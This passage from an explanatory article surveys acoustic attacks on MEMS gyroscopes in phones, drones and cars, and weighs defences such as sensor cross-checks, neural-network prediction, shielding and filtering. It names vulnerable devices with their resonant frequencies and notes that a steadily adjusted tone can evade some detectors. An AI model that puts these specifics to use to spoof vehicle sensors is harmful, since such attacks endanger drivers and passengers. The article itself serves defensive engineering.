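27.8 m/s × 0.035 radians/s = 0.97 m/s²,

or about 0.1 g. If the accelerometer reads zero, one of the two sensors must be wrong, unless the road is banked. The check is weaker at low speed, because the same rotation at 30 km/h produces only 0.03 g.

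### A neural network that replaces the reading

Hong and colleagues propose a defence that predicts the rotation rate with an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a type of neural network for data that changes over time. The network receives the last ten values of the steering angle, the sideways acceleration and the calculated rotation rate. It doesn't use the gyroscope's reading, so an attack on the gyroscope can't corrupt the prediction.

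The program then adds up the differences between predicted and measured rotation over a short period. A single bump in the road adds little, while a lasting false signal quickly raises the total. When the total exceeds a threshold, the stability program receives the prediction instead of the measurement. In both simulated attacks, the car's rotation stayed close to the correct value.

The paper gives no true or false positive rates. The threshold is the average total error from 100 runs under various road conditions. If those runs contained no attacks, the total error would exceed the threshold in roughly half of ordinary driving.

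A real skid is the most dangerous case for this defence. The stability program activates when the car doesn't turn as the steering suggests, but the network uses the same mismatch to detect attacks. If the network classified a skid on ice as an attack, it could replace the true reading with a normal one and prevent the program from correcting the skid. The training data would need to include many skids, and the published results cover only a straight drive and a lane change.

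### Attacks on image stabilisers

In the Poltergeist attack of 2021, sound made a camera's image stabiliser correct for movement that wasn't happening, which blurred the picture. According to Gao and colleagues, the only target was a Samsung S20 phone, whose accelerometer resonates at 19.2 kHz, too high for most people to hear.

A car camera fixed rigidly behind the windscreen may not need a stabiliser, and leaving it out removes the problem. For cameras that do need one, *Banshee* suggests visual odometry, which estimates the camera's rotation from how the scene shifts between frames. If the estimate differs from the gyroscope's reading, the camera limits how fast its motorised mount can turn. The researchers observed that this limit lowered the attack success rate, but it would also make the camera slower to follow real movements.

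### Subtracting the sound inside the sensor

Soobramaney also proposed adding a second gyroscope whose mass is not driven to vibrate. Without that vibration there is no Coriolis force, so the second sensor responds to sound but not to rotation. Subtracting its output from the normal gyroscope's should leave the true rotation.

This worked in simulation. Experiments with five gyroscopes supported the main assumption, that sound adds nearly the same error at any rotation rate. But Soobramaney didn't build a matched pair, and matching is the difficult part. With the light damping in his model, a mass whose resonant frequency is 1 percent away from the sound's frequency moves only about a thirty-fifth as far as one that matches it. The resonant frequencies of his seven copies of the same gyroscope differed by up to 5 percent. He suggests making both sensors side by side on one silicon wafer,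 which should reduce the difference.

*A Filtering Algorithm of MEMS Gyroscope to Resist Acoustic Interference* describes a filter that needs only one vibrating mass. A gyroscope normally measures rotation by comparing the mass's sideways vibration with its driven vibration. The filter adds a second comparison, a quarter of a cycle out of step with the first. Ideally, rotation appears only in the first result, while sound at a frequency slightly different from the driving frequency appears in both, so the filter can estimate the sound and remove it. It removed more than 70 percent of the noise in the researchers' tests. A tone at exactly the driving frequency would be much harder to separate from rotation. Gao and colleagues object that few existing sensors provide the two signals that this type of filter needs.

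### Detecting false readings in software

*Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues, 2019) describes two detectors that need no change to the sensor. The first uses only gyroscope readings. It calculates six simple statistics for each axis, such as the highest value and the average, and a decision tree uses these to classify the readings as normal or false. The researchers trained it on recordings from phones at rest, in use and under attack, with equal numbers of normal and attacked recordings.

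An early version combined the three axes into one value. It classified 98.9 percent of the stored recordings from a Samsung Galaxy S5 correctly, but made many mistakes in live use, when it often confused attacks with ordinary movement. Treating the axes separately solved this:

| Device | Gyroscope only | Gyroscope and magnetometer |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S5 | 98.2–98.4% | 97.0–99.0% |
| LG Nexus 5X | 97.8–99.0% | 98.0–98.7% |
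| Small sensor board | 98.0% | 95.7% |

Each figure is the share of live readings that the detector classified correctly. The phones used periods of one to five seconds. If 2 percent of normal periods raised a false alarm, a car that checked its gyroscope once a second would have 72 false alarms an hour.

The detector also depends on training on similar attacks. When the researchers trained it only on normal readings, it was still 99.2 percent accurate on the Galaxy S5, but accuracy fell to 72 and 75 percent on two other phones, for which they had less data. An attacker who can reproduce a valid reading, such as a recording of a real turn, can fool the detector.

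The second detector uses the magnetometer to catch such readings. When a device rotates, the Earth's magnetic field appears to rotate the other way, so the two sensors should satisfy

change in magnetic field per second = −(rotation rate × magnetic field),

where × is the cross product of two vectors. The detector raises an alarm if the two sides disagree too much in at least 80 percent of the measurements in a period. It would miss an attacker who falsifies both sensors consistently, and it was only 74 percent accurate on stored data from an iPhone SE.

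This check would be difficult in a car. On a level road, only the horizontal part of the Earth's field changes as the car turns, and in much of Europe and North America that part is around 20 microtesla. A false rotation of 2 degrees per second would create a disagreement of only 0.7 microtesla per second, and a passing lorry or a steel bridge can change the field by more than that. Comparing the gyroscope with sideways acceleration is probably more reliable at high speed.

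### Recovering the true signal

Detecting an attack isn't enough to keep a drone in the air, so Jeong and colleagues designed a program, UnRocker, to recover the true readings. Earlier methods worked for only a few seconds or needed other sensors that the attack hadn't affected. UnRocker uses only the affected gyroscopes and accelerometers and is meant for attacks that last the whole flight.

The irregular sampling that made the drones crash also makes the false signal resemble random noise. UnRocker relies on this resemblance to remove the false signal with a denoising autoencoder, a neural network trained to turn noisy data into clean data. The network typically compresses a short series of readings into fewer numbers and reconstructs the series from them. The compression preserves the regular patterns of real motion but discards most of the noise.

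The researchers built a test system from the open-source flight software PX4 and models of resonating sensors, which let them repeat attacks without destroying drones. They demonstrated UnRocker in realistic scenarios and on physical sensors, and published their code and data. This is better evidence than theory alone, but it comes from drones. A car moves differently, so the network would need to be retrained on data from that vehicle and its sensors, including data from skids and collisions.

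A steady false signal is a more serious problem because it doesn't resemble noise. Gao and colleagues continuously adjusted their sound to compensate for changes in the sensor's sampling rate. On stationary devices, they produced false rotation readings of up to 50 degrees per second in either direction, with fluctuations of about 0.1 degrees per second or less. They consider the difference from real readings too small to detect. UnRocker and the single-sensor detector would probably both accept such a signal as real motion.

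This kind of control is harder on a moving target. Gao and colleagues could crash moving drones from a distance, but steering them required a device attached to the drone. They also list the gyroscope of Baidu's Apollo D-KIT, a development vehicle for self-driving software, as vulnerable at 27.5 kHz, although their complete demonstrations used phones and a drone.

### Shields and software for cars already on the road

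A shield weakens every airborne sound in its frequency range, including one that imitates real motion perfectly. It needs no training and raises no false alarms. But fitting it to an existing car requires opening a sealed control unit, finding room around the chip and checking the sensor's calibration afterwards. Such a retrofit is realistic for a small fleet of driverless taxis, but hardly for millions of private cars.

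Manufacturers can send software to many existing cars, provided the control unit has enough computing power and receives the necessary readings. The simplest update would compare the gyroscope's readings with those from sensors that the stability program already uses. Sideways acceleration is the best check at high speed. Wheel speeds are less helpful for detecting small errors. On a car with 1.6 metres between its left and right wheels, a turn of 2 degrees per second makes their speeds differ by only 0.2 km/h, and a slightly soft tyre can cause the same difference at 100 km/h.

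When the sensors disagree for long enough, the stability program could switch itself off and warn the driver, as it does when a sensor fails. That is safer than braking the wrong wheel, but the car has no help in a real skid. A driverless car should also slow down gradually and leave more room around other vehicles. An attacker could trigger this shutdown, so the car should turn the program back on as soon as the sensors agree again.

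A car's own speakers are easier to deal with, because manufacturers could limit them to frequencies below 20 kHz without passengers noticing. This would prevent someone from using a music file to attack gyroscopes that resonate at 26 or 27 kHz, though many audio systems can't reproduce such high frequencies anyway. A gyroscope that resonates at 8 kHz would still need a shield or a reliable comparison with another sensor, because the speakers have to play frequencies in that range for music.
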